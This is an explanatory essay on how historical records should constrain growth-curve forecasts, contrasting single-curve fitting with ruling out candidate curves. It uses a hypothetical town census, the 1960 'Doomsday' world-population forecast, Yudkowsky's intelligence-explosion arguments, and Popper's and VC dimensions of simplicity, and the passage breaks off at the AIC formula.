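# Ruling Out Growth Curves versus Fitting One: How Historical Evidence Should Constrain a Forecast

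## Two ways to use a historical record

Forecasts of population, technology or economic output usually start from a historical record, a series of past observations that each carry some error. To extend the record, a forecaster needs a growth curve, which is a formula that gives a quantity as a function of time or of investment. Many formulas can match the same record. The forecaster can extend the one that matches best, or start from many candidate curves, discard those inconsistent with the record, and forecast from all that remain. The two methods can produce different forecasts from the same record, and very different estimates of how uncertain those forecasts are.

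A hypothetical town has held five censuses, ten years apart. The counts were 10,000, 12,000, 15,000, 18,000 and 22,000 people, and each may be wrong by up to 1,000. The council wants to know how many people will live there 20 years after the last census. The table compares the counts with three growth curves, in thousands of people.

| | Year 0 | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 | Year 40 | Forecast for year 60 |
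|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 10.0 | 12.0 | 15.0 | 18.0 | 22.0 | |
| Exponential curve | 10.0 | 12.2 | 14.8 | 18.1 | 22.0 | 32.7 |
| Hyperbolic curve | 10.4 | 12.0 | 14.2 | 17.3 | 22.3 | 52.0 |
| Logistic curve | 9.6 | 12.5 | 15.6 | 18.7 | 21.4 | 25.6 |

The exponential curve stays within 200 people of every count. A forecaster who wants a single curve will choose it and report about 33,000. The other two fit less closely, but both stay within 1,000 people of every count, so the censuses don't rule them out. A forecaster who keeps all three must tell the council to expect between 26,000 and 52,000. Even that range is too narrow, because the censuses don't rule out slightly different versions of each curve either.

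### Formulas and fits

A parameter is a number inside a formula that the forecaster can adjust, such as the growth of 21.8% per decade in the exponential curve above. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, derives each of the three formulas from a rule for how fast the quantity N changes with time t:

- Exponential growth follows N(t) = N₀ × e^(t/T), from the rule dN/dt = N/T. The quantity grows by the same percentage in every unit of time, so the doubling time is constant, at about 0.69 × T. The town's exponential curve doubles every 35 years.
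- Hyperbolic growth follows N(t) = C / (s − t), from the rule dN/dt = N²/C. The percentage growth rate rises in proportion to the quantity itself. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the formula reaches infinity at the date s. For the town, that date is 35 years after the last census.
- Logistic growth follows N(t) = K / (1 + e^((m − t)/T)), from the rule dN/dt = (N/T) × (1 − N/K). Growth is almost exponential at first, then slows and levels off at the ceiling K. The curve passes half of K at the date m. The town's logistic curve has a ceiling of 30,000.

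*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a study of AI systems that help to build their successors, covers several of these cases with one equation, dA/dt = k × A^r, where A is a measure of capability. If r is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. If r equals 1, growth is exponential, and for any r above 1, A reaches infinity at a finite date. Growth can also be superexponential, meaning that its doubling time keeps shrinking, without ever reaching infinity. Under dA/dt = A × log(A), for example, A grows as an exponential of an exponential, which is finite at every date.

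Forecasters usually set the parameters by least squares. They square the difference between the record and the curve at each observation, then add up the squares. The best fit is the curve with the smallest total. For the town, that is the exponential curve, with a total of 0.06, compared with 1.4 for the hyperbolic and 1.6 for the logistic.

The smallest total does not always stand out so clearly. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette (2001) tried to fit curves that end in a finite-time singularity to two thousand years of population and output estimates, and to share prices. They called the direct fit "highly degenerate", meaning that many different solutions had typical errors within a few per cent of one another, although a computer will still return one of them as the best.

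### Yudkowsky's statement of the distinction

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked what returns a mind can expect from "cognitive reinvestment", which means using its intelligence to build better minds. The answer bears on whether an AI that improves itself would soon run out of gains or set off what the statistician I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion" in 1965.

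People who disagreed about this cited the same history, and section 4 of the paper proposes that they restate their positions as growth curves. Yudkowsky writes that using history to falsify such curves, or to change their probabilities, is "importantly not the same as curve-fitting". A forecaster who names one exact curve often claims more than anyone knows. His example is the difficulty of the evolutionary step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*. An honest forecast needs wide intervals to reflect this ignorance. In the method Yudkowsky describes, the forecaster starts with a space of regular curves and relates combinations of them to particular historical events. The forecaster then rules out the combinations that don't match history and integrates or samples over the rest.

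A regular curve follows a simple, steady rule, with no unexplained breaks or bends. Without some such restriction, the procedure would yield nothing, because a curve that passes through all five of the town's censuses and drops to zero a year later also agrees with the record. No past observation can exclude such a curve, so the forecaster has to exclude it, or give it a very low probability, beforehand.

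Historical records often test curves in combination. Suppose the town's population depends on the number of jobs, and the number of jobs depends on investment. The censuses test only the combined result of these two curves. A steep curve for jobs and a flat one for residents may match the counts as well as a flat curve for jobs and a steep one for residents. The record can therefore rule out a pair of curves, but each curve may still fit when paired with a different one.

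Integrating over the surviving curves means averaging their forecasts, with each curve weighted by its probability. Sampling means drawing many surviving curves at random and seeing how their forecasts spread, which gives nearly the same answer with less algebra. Both methods need a weight for each curve, which has to come from probabilities assigned beforehand because discarding curves does not supply it. Yudkowsky's procedure therefore contains a Bayesian element even where it only rules out curves. He presents the procedure as a matter of principle and leaves the calculation as an open problem.

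### Three procedures

Full Bayesian updating goes further than discarding. It changes the weight of every curve according to how well the curve predicted the record. It needs four terms:

- The prior is the set of probabilities that the forecaster gives to the curves before looking at the record. Van de Schoot, Depaoli and colleagues, in *Bayesian statistics and modelling*, define it as researchers' beliefs about a model's parameters before they see the data. A forecaster with no preference might give each of the town's three curves a prior of one third.
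- The likelihood of a curve is the probability it gave to the record that was observed. If census errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1,000 people, the exponential curve made the five counts about twice as probable as either of the others did.
- The posterior is the set of probabilities after the record: prior times likelihood, rescaled to add up to one. The exponential curve ends with about one half, and the other two with about a quarter each.
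- A credible interval is a range that contains the unknown value with a stated probability, given the prior, the candidate curves and the record. For the town, the 90% interval runs from 26,000 to 52,000, since the curves at both ends hold far more than 5% each.

These terms complete the list of what each procedure requires and what it returns.

| Procedure | What it takes in | What it gives back |
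|---|---|---|
| Fitting one curve | The record, a formula, and a measure of mismatch such as least squares | One set of parameter values and one forecast, often with an interval around it |
| Ruling curves out | The record, a set of candidate curves, and a tolerance, the largest mismatch allowed | The surviving curves and the range of their forecasts |
| Bayesian updating | The record, a set of candidate curves, a prior, and an assumption about how probable errors of each size are | A posterior probability for every curve, and credible intervals for the forecast |

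Ruling out curves is a special case of Bayesian updating. Suppose that every census error up to 1,000 people is equally probable and that larger errors are impossible. All surviving curves then have the same likelihood and all others have a likelihood of zero, so the survivors keep the proportions they had in the prior. The town's three curves would each stay at one third. With bell-shaped errors, the exponential curve's probability rises relative to the others because it fits the record more closely. Whether that rise is justified depends on how well the forecaster knows the distribution of the errors. If the standard deviation of the errors were 500 people instead of 1,000, the exponential curve's posterior probability would be 89%.

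Costa (2025), in *Evidence and Elimination*, argues that scientific falsification has always been Bayesian in this sense. On this account, a theory is refuted when the probability it gives the data, averaged over all the values its parameters might take, is vanishingly small compared with a rival's, not merely when an observation contradicts it. Costa uses the orbits of Uranus and Mercury as examples. The irregular motion of Uranus did not refute Newton's theory of gravity, because an unseen planet could explain it, and astronomers found Neptune. No such addition could account for Mercury's orbit, which Einstein's theory predicted without any adjustable parameter.

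A fixed tolerance lets a forecaster reject every candidate curve, which a comparison between rivals does not. Suppose the town's main employer closes and a sixth census counts 5,000 people. All three curves are off by far more than 1,000, so the forecaster discards them all and can see that the list of candidates was wrong. Bayesian updating still has to divide a total probability of one among the same three curves, and nearly all of it goes to the logistic curve, whose value for that year was about 24,000. A forecaster who looks only at the posterior will see near-certainty. In a footnote, Yudkowsky gives the related warning that many important theorems of Bayesian probability do not apply when the model space contains nothing like reality.

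### Why an interval depends on the form of the curve

Forecasters who fit one curve usually put an interval around it, but this doesn't meet Yudkowsky's objection, because the interval can exclude forecasts from other curves that the record allows. For the town, if the census counts have a standard deviation of 1,000 people, the starting level and growth rate of the exponential curve are somewhat uncertain, and the standard calculation gives a 90% interval of about 29,000 to 37,000 for the forecast year. Forecasters commonly estimate the census errors from the gaps between the counts and the fitted curve. Those gaps are small here, so this method gives a narrower interval of roughly 32,000 to 33,500. The hyperbolic forecast of 52,000 and the logistic forecast of 26,000 lie outside both intervals, although the censuses ruled out neither curve.

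The calculation contains no mistake. It gives the range of populations to expect if growth is exponential, and the "if" tends to disappear when someone reports the result. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, makes the condition explicit by splitting a model into its structure S, here the form of the curve, and its parameters θ. With y for the unknown future value, x for the record and S₀ for the chosen form, the usual forecast is

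p(y | x, S₀) = ∫ p(y | x, θ, S₀) p(θ | x, S₀) dθ

The integral runs over the parameters only. To include uncertainty about the form as well, the forecaster has to average over structures, which for a finite list of forms gives

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, S) p(S | x)

Fitting one curve is equivalent to using the second formula with a prior probability of one on S₀ and zero on everything else. Few forecasters would defend that prior, particularly when they chose S₀ by searching the same record. But Chatfield (1998) reports in *Prediction Intervals* that the most common way to compute an interval is to condition on a best-fitting model, and that such intervals tend to be too narrow.

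Models that fit the same data well can still give very different estimates. *Strong model dependence in statistical analysis* (Copas and Eguchi, 2018) uses a textbook table of heart disease in four groups, ordered by blood pressure, to estimate the risk in the third group. A model that spaces the four groups evenly gives a 95% confidence interval (the non-Bayesian counterpart of a credible interval) of about 7.7% to 11.9%. Another model, in which the risk rises only in the highest group, gives about 4.6% to 7.2%. Both models pass the standard test of fit, but their intervals do not overlap.

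That example concerns a group for which data exist. A forecast has to go beyond the data, where curves that agree over the historical record give different predictions. *Quantifying sources of uncertainty in drug discovery predictions with probabilistic models* (2021) compares the intervals of three models with the interval of their average. As the prediction moves further past the observations, the average's interval quickly becomes the widest, partly because the models' predictions diverge.

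Averaging forecasts widens an interval only as much as the forecasts differ. Draper describes a Stanford University working group that forecast the price of oil in the early 1980s, using ten econometric models and twelve scenarios for supply, demand and growth. Under the group's reference scenario, the equally weighted average of the ten models put the 1986 price at about $39, with 90% limits of $27 and $51. Governments and companies invested an estimated $500 billion based on forecasts like these. The actual price was about $13. All ten models in the average used inputs from the reference scenario, while one of the other eleven scenarios had produced forecasts fairly close to what happened.

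## Fitting one curve: the population forecast for 2026

In November 1960, *Science* published *Doomsday*, in which von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a single curve to two thousand years of world population estimates. The curve reaches infinity late in 2026, and they named the day as Friday, 13 November. That day has passed, and the world has about 8.3 billion people. *Doomsday* gives the formula, its parameters and the margins of error, so anyone can compare the forecast with the 66 years of population data that followed.

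### From cooperation to a date

The three authors worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. They started from the rule dN/dt = a × N, where the growth rate a is births minus deaths per person per year. They asked how this rate changes as a population grows.

The usual answer was that it falls. Animals in a crowded environment compete for food and space, and the simplest rule for this is a = a₀ − a₁ × N, which produces a logistic curve with its ceiling at a₀/a₁. The authors accepted that such curves describe fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes. Humans, they argued, are different because they communicate. People can form coalitions until the whole population acts like one player in a game against nature, and a larger coalition may protect its members better. The growth rate would then rise with the population:

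a = a₀ × N^(1/k)

Putting this into the first rule gives dN/dt = a₀ × N^(1 + 1/k). Dividing both sides by N^(1 + 1/k) and integrating gives k × N^(−1/k) = a₀ × (t₀ − t), where t₀ is a constant of integration. Solving for N gives the formula they fitted:

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k, where K = (k/a₀)^k

The authors called t₀, the date at which N becomes infinite, "doomsday". If k equals 1, the curve is the simple hyperbola from the town example. The growth rate is k/(t₀ − t), so it is about 2% a year when 50 years remain and about 10% when 10 years remain. Each doubling takes about half of the time that remains. (The paper prints this fraction as 0.445, but its own equation gives 0.503.)

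For data, the authors collected 24 estimates of world population from reference works such as the *Encyclopedia Americana* and the *World Almanac*. The estimates ran from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and the authors dropped any that seemed to copy another. Least squares gave three values:

- t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years
- K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹
- k = 0.990 ± 0.009

The root mean square deviation, a measure of the typical gap between an estimate and the curve, was about 7%.

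The date 2026.87 falls in mid-November, but a margin of 5.50 years makes the exact day meaningless. Von Foerster's birthday was 13 November. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, "It was a joke."

### What the margin of 5.50 years measures

The margin comes from the scatter of the 24 estimates around the curve. If population follows the formula and the estimates miss it at random by about 7%, the fitted date is uncertain by several years. The paper attaches no probability to the margin. Elsewhere it says that doomsday can be predicted to within about 10 years, which is close to twice the 5.50-year margin.

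Like the intervals for the town, the margin depends on the chosen form of the curve. Fitting k to the data did allow for some other forms. When k is very large, N^(1/k) hardly changes as N grows, and the curve becomes exponential. The fitted k of 0.990 is very far from that, so the data did count against a constant growth rate. But the growth rate rises with N for every positive k, so no curve in the family ever slows down. Choosing this family in effect gave a slowdown a prior probability of zero. More data of the same kind would have narrowed the margin around 2026, but the forecast would still have excluded the possibility that there is no doomsday date.

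The margin may be too small even if growth is hyperbolic, because a larger exponent can offset a later date. Yakovenko reports that Johansen and Sornette set the date of infinity at 2030, 2040 and 2050 in turn, fitted the exponent to population data up to 2000, and got 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. At that rate, 5.50 years of uncertainty in the date corresponds to about 0.07 in the exponent, nearly eight times the margin that the 1960 paper gives for k. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different data. The margin also treats the scatter as error in the estimates, whereas in a model such as David Roodman's, random shocks affect growth itself and accumulate.

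### Could Elizabeth I have predicted the date?

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" supported its forecast by claiming that, with its formula and the population evidence of their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These shrinking errors make it look as if history kept confirming the forecast with growing precision.

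Much of that precision comes from being closer to the date. Charlemagne, in 800, was about 1,230 years from 2026, so an error of 300 years is 24% of the time remaining. The figure is 26% for Elizabeth in 1600, about 14% for Napoleon, and about 15% for the authors, with an error of 10 years out of 67. Fitting a hyperbola tends to give an error proportional to the time remaining, so the error in years shrinks as the date approaches, even if the curve is about to fail.

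Later reconstructions of past population also contradict the claim. Yakovenko fitted a curve to estimates from 10,000 BCE to 1700 CE and found that it reaches infinity in the year 3130. Elizabeth died in 1603, so if she had fitted the same kind of curve to these estimates, she would probably have been wrong by about a thousand years. Charlemagne would have had even less data. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska, 2025) reports that world population stayed near 200 million for more than 500 years in antiquity, and a curve fitted to a flat record gives no date. The 1960 formula gives only about 95 million people for the year 0. That formula was based on older estimates, but the difference shows that the early part of the record was uncertain by much more than 7%.

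### The forecast and the population since 1960

Within months, in March 1961, *Science* printed letters from critics, including those by Robertson, Bond and colleagues (1961) in *Doomsday*, along with the authors' reply. According to Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues, critics at the time objected to an exotic prediction, the lack of a model to support it, and suspicious simplicity. In 1962 the public health expert Harold Dorn predicted that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability", according to a *Science* news story quoted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026).

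Dorn was wrong about the timing. The table compares the formula with United Nations figures from the 2024 revision of *World Population Prospects*, in billions of people at the middle of each year. The UN figure for 2026 is a projection.

| Year | 1960 formula | United Nations |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.81 | 3.02 |
| 1970 | 3.31 | 3.69 |
| 1980 | 4.01 | 4.45 |
| 1990 | 5.10 | 5.33 |
| 2000 | 7.01 | 6.17 |
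| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.02 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.89 |
| 2026 | 479 | 8.30 |

For three decades the world's population was higher than the formula predicted, by about 12% in 1970 and 4% in 1990. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby, a systems scientist who followed the forecast for years, published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", which he lists in *Papers on World Population*. The population fell below the formula's figure in about 1993 or 1994, halfway between the forecast's publication and its doomsday date. The historian Alan MacEachern, whom Gibbs also interviewed, dates the failure to about 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, still has the population ahead in 1994, but the two numbers were then so close that a small revision of the data can reverse their order.

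After that the gap widened quickly. Shendruk (2026) calculates in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that, under the formula, population would have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

World population's growth rate had fallen behind the formula's much earlier than its total did. Population grew by 20% in the 1970s, compared with 21% under the formula. It grew by 20% again in the 1980s, when the formula required 27%, and by 16% in the 1990s, when the formula required 37%. The total took years longer to fall behind because population had started ahead of the curve. A forecaster who checked only the total in 1987 would therefore have concluded that doomsday might come early, even though the growth rate showed that the acceleration had stopped.

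Growth slowed mainly because people had fewer children. The average woman had about 5.3 children in 1963 and has about 2.2 now (James, *In 1963, the average woman on Earth had about 5.3 children*, 2026). The UN expects the world average to fall below the replacement rate, the number of children per woman needed for each generation to replace the one before, around 2050. An analysis covered in IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) concludes that it probably already has.

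Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". The formula doesn't, but the paper's last section proposes a "peoplo-stat", a social mechanism to hold the population at a chosen level. The paper calculates that this would mean halving the birth rate, to a little over two children per family, and mentions taxes on larger families as one way to do it. Fertility has since fallen to almost exactly that level, mostly through parents' choices.

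Von Foerster may never have meant the date as a prediction. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, published when the paper was new, reported that he did not believe the population would become infinite and used the equation to attract attention. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the paper with him and describes it as tongue-in-cheek, partly a demonstration that a fixed model of a self-regulating system is hopeless. The whole paper is harder to read that way, because it expresses "considerable confidence" that technology will keep feeding a growing population for at least three more generations. Whatever the intent, the formula and its margin did not include the slowdown that the paper recommended.

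### What several curves would have shown in 1960

A forecaster in 1960 who began with several curves could have ruled out the single exponential and the logistic, because the growth rate never rises under either. In the paper's fit, it had risen from about 0.05% a year at the start of the record to about 1.4% in 1958. The record therefore ruled out the rival that the paper discussed, at least as one curve for the whole two thousand years. The paper had set that rival aside with an argument about human communication and reported no attempt to fit it.

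A curve that accelerates first and levels off later is much harder to exclude. The simplest example adds the logistic's ceiling to the hyperbolic rule:

dN/dt = a₀ × N² × (1 − N/M)

Growth is almost hyperbolic while N is far below the ceiling M, and it stops as N approaches M.

This rule can be compared with the 1960 formula, which stands in here for the 24 estimates. With a suitable choice of the other parameters, the curve stays within 3% of the formula from the year 0 to 1958 if the ceiling is 30 billion, and within 5% if it is 12 billion. The estimates typically differ from the formula by 7%, so they could not have ruled out either ceiling, though they might have made the lower one somewhat less probable.

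The three curves give different forecasts for the middle of 2026. The curve with a ceiling of 12 billion reaches about 7 billion people, and the one with a ceiling of 30 billion reaches about 13 billion. The formula without a ceiling gives 479 billion, and then infinity before the end of the year. The actual figure, 8.3 billion, is between the first two. The forecaster would have been correct to report that the population in 2026 might be 7 billion or 13 billion, and that whether a ceiling existed, and where, could not be determined from the record.

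Facts from outside the record could have narrowed the range. According to the story that Slashdot quotes, demographers pointed out that a population cannot double in less than nine months, the length of a pregnancy. The objection is sound but weak. Under the formula, the doubling time drops below nine months only in May 2025, so the objection rules out the last year and a half of the curve but not the forecast of 28.6 billion people in 2020. A limit on how many children women were likely to have would have ruled out much more, but choosing that limit meant forecasting fertility, which was already the main uncertainty.

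Uncertainty about the ceiling lasted well beyond 1960. As the world's population was passing 4 billion, Keyfitz (1977) noted in *Population of the World and Its Regions, 1975-2050* that the growth rate at the time would lead to about 15 billion by 2050, while others thought the population had already reached its ceiling.

### Two new fits to the longer record

Physicists have since fitted new curves to a record that is both longer and more detailed. Yakovenko covers the years from 10,000 BCE to 2023 CE, using one equation for most of that time:

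dN/dt = N/T + N²/C

When the population is small, the first term is larger and growth is nearly exponential. When it is large, the second term takes over and growth becomes hyperbolic. Yakovenko divides the record before 2000 into three regimes:

- From 10,000 to 3000 BCE, growth was roughly exponential, with a doubling time of about 1,900 years.
- From 3000 BCE to about 1700 CE, growth was faster than exponential, but the same values of T and C still fit.
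- From about 1700 to 2000, growth was hyperbolic and headed for infinity in 2030. C fell to about a quarter of its earlier value, so a population of a given size added about four times as many people a year.

Yakovenko attributes the change around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. The new fit's date of 2030 is within the margin that von Foerster and colleagues gave, which partly supports their fit. But the new fit applies to three centuries, whereas they assumed one rule for two thousand years. The growth rate they extended into the future came from an unusual period. The economist Javier Birchenall, in a 2026 commentary that Slashdot quotes, calls the forecast a cautionary tale about "extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances".

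To show where hyperbolic growth ended, Yakovenko plots 1/N, the inverse of the population. A hyperbola then becomes a straight line that falls to zero at the date of infinity. The data follow such a line until about 2000 and then bend away above it. To match the bend, he combines the hyperbolic value N_h with a maximum population N_max:

1/N² = 1/N_h² + 1/N_max²

The best-fitting curve peaks at 8.23 billion people in 2030, the year the hyperbola would have become infinite, and falls to 5.8 billion by 2062.

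The peak comes from the formula more than from the data, which contain no decline. The new curve is nearly symmetrical around 2030, so its fall has to mirror its rise. Yakovenko tests one alternative, a curve by the physicist Sergei Kapitza that levels off without falling. He rejects it because Kapitza put the fastest growth around 2000 or 2007, which does not match the straight line's date of 2030. This doesn't rule out other curves that level off. The UN's figure of 8.30 billion for 2026 is already above Yakovenko's maximum. He fitted World Bank data, which are slightly lower than the UN's, but not by enough to explain the difference. The UN's projection, which follows births and deaths by age, has the population growing to about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

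Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues look at the growth rate instead of the total. They find that it matches the hyperbola well from about 1680 to 1966 and has fallen steadily since. They date the departure more than thirty years earlier than Yakovenko does because, as in the comparison above, a change shows up in growth rates before it shows up in totals. For the period after 1966 they fit a different curve, in which population rises in proportion to (t − 1919)^1.1. This is only slightly faster than a straight line and has no peak. From 1970 to 2024 the curve grows by a factor of 2.21, as do the UN figures. Extended to 2062, it gives about 11.5 billion people, twice as many as Yakovenko's curve does.

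## Choosing which curves to test

The 1960 population forecast failed because it was based only on curves in which growth speeds up forever. A forecaster who tries to avoid that mistake by considering every possible curve can't rule out any forecast, however long the historical record is.

### Why the candidates cannot include everything

The town's exponential curve gives about 33,000 people for year 60. A forecaster can add this term to it, where t is the year and c is any constant:

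c × t × (t − 10) × (t − 20) × (t − 30) × (t − 40)

The term is zero in every census year, so the new curve fits the five counts just as well as the old one. In year 60 the term equals 72,000,000 × c, so choosing c can produce any forecast for that year.

| Forecast for year 60 | Largest gap from the exponential curve, years 0 to 40 |
|---|---|
| 0 people | 165 people |
| 100,000 people | 340 people |
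| 1,000,000 people | 4,900 people |

If the town had counted its people every year and the counts had followed the exponential curve, they would have ruled out the forecast of a million but not the other two, since a gap of 340 people is well within the census error of 1,000. More frequent counts limit how much a curve can vary between them, but they don't constrain it after year 40.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman used emeralds to illustrate the same difficulty, which he called the new riddle of induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* gives his definition of an invented word, "grue". A thing is grue if it is examined before some future date and is green, or if it is not examined before that date and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The record therefore supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but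 the two statements predict different colors for the first emerald dug up after the date.

The date in the definition of "grue" does not by itself make the word less fit for prediction than "green", because which word needs a date in its definition depends on the words you start with. Goodman showed this with a second invented word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as "grue if examined before the date, and otherwise bleen".

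Growth curves have a milder version of this problem. An exponential is a straight line on a graph of log(N), a hyperbola is straight on a graph of 1/N, and a logistic with ceiling K is straight on a graph of log(N/(K − N)). Each looks like the simplest curve on its own scale and bends on the other two.

Goodman's solution relies on habit. People have made many more predictions with "green" than with "grue", so "green" is better "entrenched", and a hypothesis in entrenched terms overrides its rivals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this explains how people choose but does not show that their choices are reliable. Habit would exclude the curve on which the town has no people in year 60, but it does not decide between the exponential, the hyperbola and the logistic, because forecasters have used all three for generations. Goodman calls two conflicting hypotheses "nonprojectible"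 when both have support and neither overrides the other, which is a reason to keep all three curves for the town.

### What "regular" can mean

Forecasters usually deal with this by considering only regular curves, but they can mean several things by the word.

One meaning is smoothness. The term added above has no jumps or corners, so a smoothness rule has to limit how fast growth may change. On the curve that forecasts zero, the town grows by 22% in the last decade of the record, shrinks by 3% in the next, and loses everyone in the one after that. Suppose the forecaster lets each decade's growth differ from the previous decade's by at most six percentage points. This rules out the zero forecast and also the hyperbolic curve, whose growth per decade rises from 29% to 40% and then 67%. The exponential and the logistic both pass. Removing the hyperbola lowers the highest forecast from 52,000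 to 33,000, but no census supports the rule that removed it, and the hyperbola changes at a constant rate when measured as 1/N.

A curve can also count as regular because it has no special break at the present moment. Human engineers have improved computer chips at a fairly steady pace. Yudkowsky says it would be "a specific unsupported miraculous irregularity" if chips suddenly became much harder to improve just as AI systems started to design them, because nothing in the record links the two events. He accepts that difficulty might jump at some random later point, and such a jump is more likely over a longer forecast. If breaks happen at random about once a century, the chance of at least one is about 1% in the coming year but about 18% in the next 20 years. World population growth, for example, began to fall away from the hyperbola in about 1966, six years after the forecast.

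Others call a curve regular if it follows from a mechanism. Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a steady interval, is usually written as a function of time. Yudkowsky recalls a graph by the futurist Ray Kurzweil that extended this trend unchanged past the point where a $1,000 computer would be a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Yudkowsky would rather treat the trend as the result of engineers working through problems of rising difficulty, so that faster engineers would produce a faster trend. If the researchers ran on the computers they were improving, a naive calculation gives one doubling in 18 months, the next in 9, the next in 4.5, and infinite speed after 36 months. He doesn't believe that figure, but he does think progress would be substantially faster. The function of time and the engineering account both fit the record from the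 decades when humans did all the research.

Yudkowsky also states an objection to such mechanisms. Unlike transistor counts, "difficulty" and "knowledge" can't be measured directly, and other hidden quantities might give entirely different answers. The objection has some force, because the 1960 population formula also came from a mechanism, human cooperation, and still failed. A mechanism helps most when researchers can check its parts separately, as they can with births and deaths.

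### Popper's measure of simplicity

The most common meaning of "regular" is that a formula has few parameters. In 1934 the philosopher Karl Popper gave a reason to care about this when he measured the simplicity of a family of curves by how many observations it takes to contradict it. The family's dimension, d, is the largest number of observations that can never contradict it. Straight lines have dimension two, because any two points lie on a line but a third may miss it.

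| Family | Popper's dimension | Fewest observations that can contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 2 | 3 |
| Circles | 3 | 4 |
| Parabolas | 4 | 5 |
| Ellipses | 5 | 6 |

For curves, Popper identified the dimension with the number of adjustable parameters. His parabolas may point in any direction on the page. If time is on the horizontal axis and the parabola has to open upwards or downwards, its formula is a + bt + ct², which has three adjustable parameters, so its dimension is 3.

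Popper preferred simple families of curves because they rule out more observations and so fail sooner if they are false. Kepler began with circular orbits, which a few observations could contradict, and their clear failure helped lead him to ellipses. Popper thought simple families were less likely to be true, because they have more ways to be wrong. Harold Jeffreys and Dorothy Wrinch had already proposed in 1921 that simpler laws should have a higher prior probability.

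Two of the town's five censuses are enough to fix an exponential curve, so the other three could have contradicted it. The 1960 population formula had three parameters to fit 24 estimates, so it had 21 chances to fail. It passed with a typical gap of 7%, but was still badly wrong about the next 66 years. We can use a family's dimension to judge how severely a record of a given length tests it, but not whether the same rule will continue to hold.

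### The Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension

Machine learning has a similar measure, the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik (2009) compare it with Popper's in *Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory*. It applies to a family of curves that might separate points labelled plus from points labelled minus. With growth curves, the labels could mark each point as above or below the curve. A family "shatters" a set of points if, for every possible labelling, some curve in the family separates the pluses from the minuses. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the family can shatter.

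Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3. A line can separate any labelling of three points that form a triangle, but no arrangement of four points allows every labelling to be separated. At the corners of a square, for example, no line separates one diagonal pair from the other. Popper's dimension for the same family is 2, because no line can separate three points in a row labelled plus, minus, plus. The two dimensions differ because VC theory uses the arrangement of points that is easiest for the family, while Popper's definition uses the hardest. By the same reasoning, Corfield and colleagues find that Popper was wrong to give ellipses a dimension of 5. No ellipse passes through three points in a row, so by his definition their dimension is 2 if the observations are exact.

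The larger problem is that the number of parameters can be a poor guide to flexibility. Corfield and colleagues give the example of the wave sin(bx), which labels points plus where it is above zero and minus where it is below. Its only parameter, b, sets how fast the wave oscillates. With b large enough, the wave can match every labelling of any number of suitably placed points, so its VC dimension is infinite. (The paper claims that this works for any distinct points, but no value of b gives plus, plus, minus, plus at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4.) Popper had called sine waves simple. Conversely, some machine-learning classifiers have very many parameters but a low VC dimension.

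Unlike Popper's measure, VC theory also gives a probabilistic limit on the chosen curve's error on new observations. The limit depends on the number of past observations, the curve's errors on them and the family's VC dimension, which must be finite. The theorem assumes that the new observations come independently from the same distribution as the old ones. A forecast for year 60 breaks that assumption, since every census came from years 0 to 40.

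Corfield and colleagues suggest that Popper may have had a different activity in mind from the one VC theory describes. VC theory deals with data that arrive passively, whereas Popper's scientists look for the observation most likely to refute their theory. A forecaster with a historical record is somewhere in between, because they can't take a new census of the distant past but can choose to examine growth rates as well as totals.

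### Why simpler families often predict better

Forster and Sober (1994) write in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories Will Provide More Accurate Predictions* that philosophers had traditionally held that data do not indicate what form a curve should take. On that view, the choice has to come from prior probabilities, simplicity or a background theory. Forster and Sober use a 1973 result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike to argue that data can support the choice of a form, provided the aim is accurate prediction.

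A record contains both a trend and errors, and a flexible family of curves fits both. For the town, a polynomial with five parameters, a + bt + ct² + dt³ + et⁴, passes exactly through all five counts and forecasts 47,000 people for year 60. If the third census had counted 1,000 more people, that forecast would rise by 45,000, while the forecast from the best-fitting straight line would rise by 200. The straight line may be the wrong shape, but an error in one census has little effect on it. New observations will have different errors, so a curve that closely fits the old errors will tend to predict worse.

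Akaike's criterion, known as AIC, sets the gain in fit against this cost:

AIC = −2 log L + 2k

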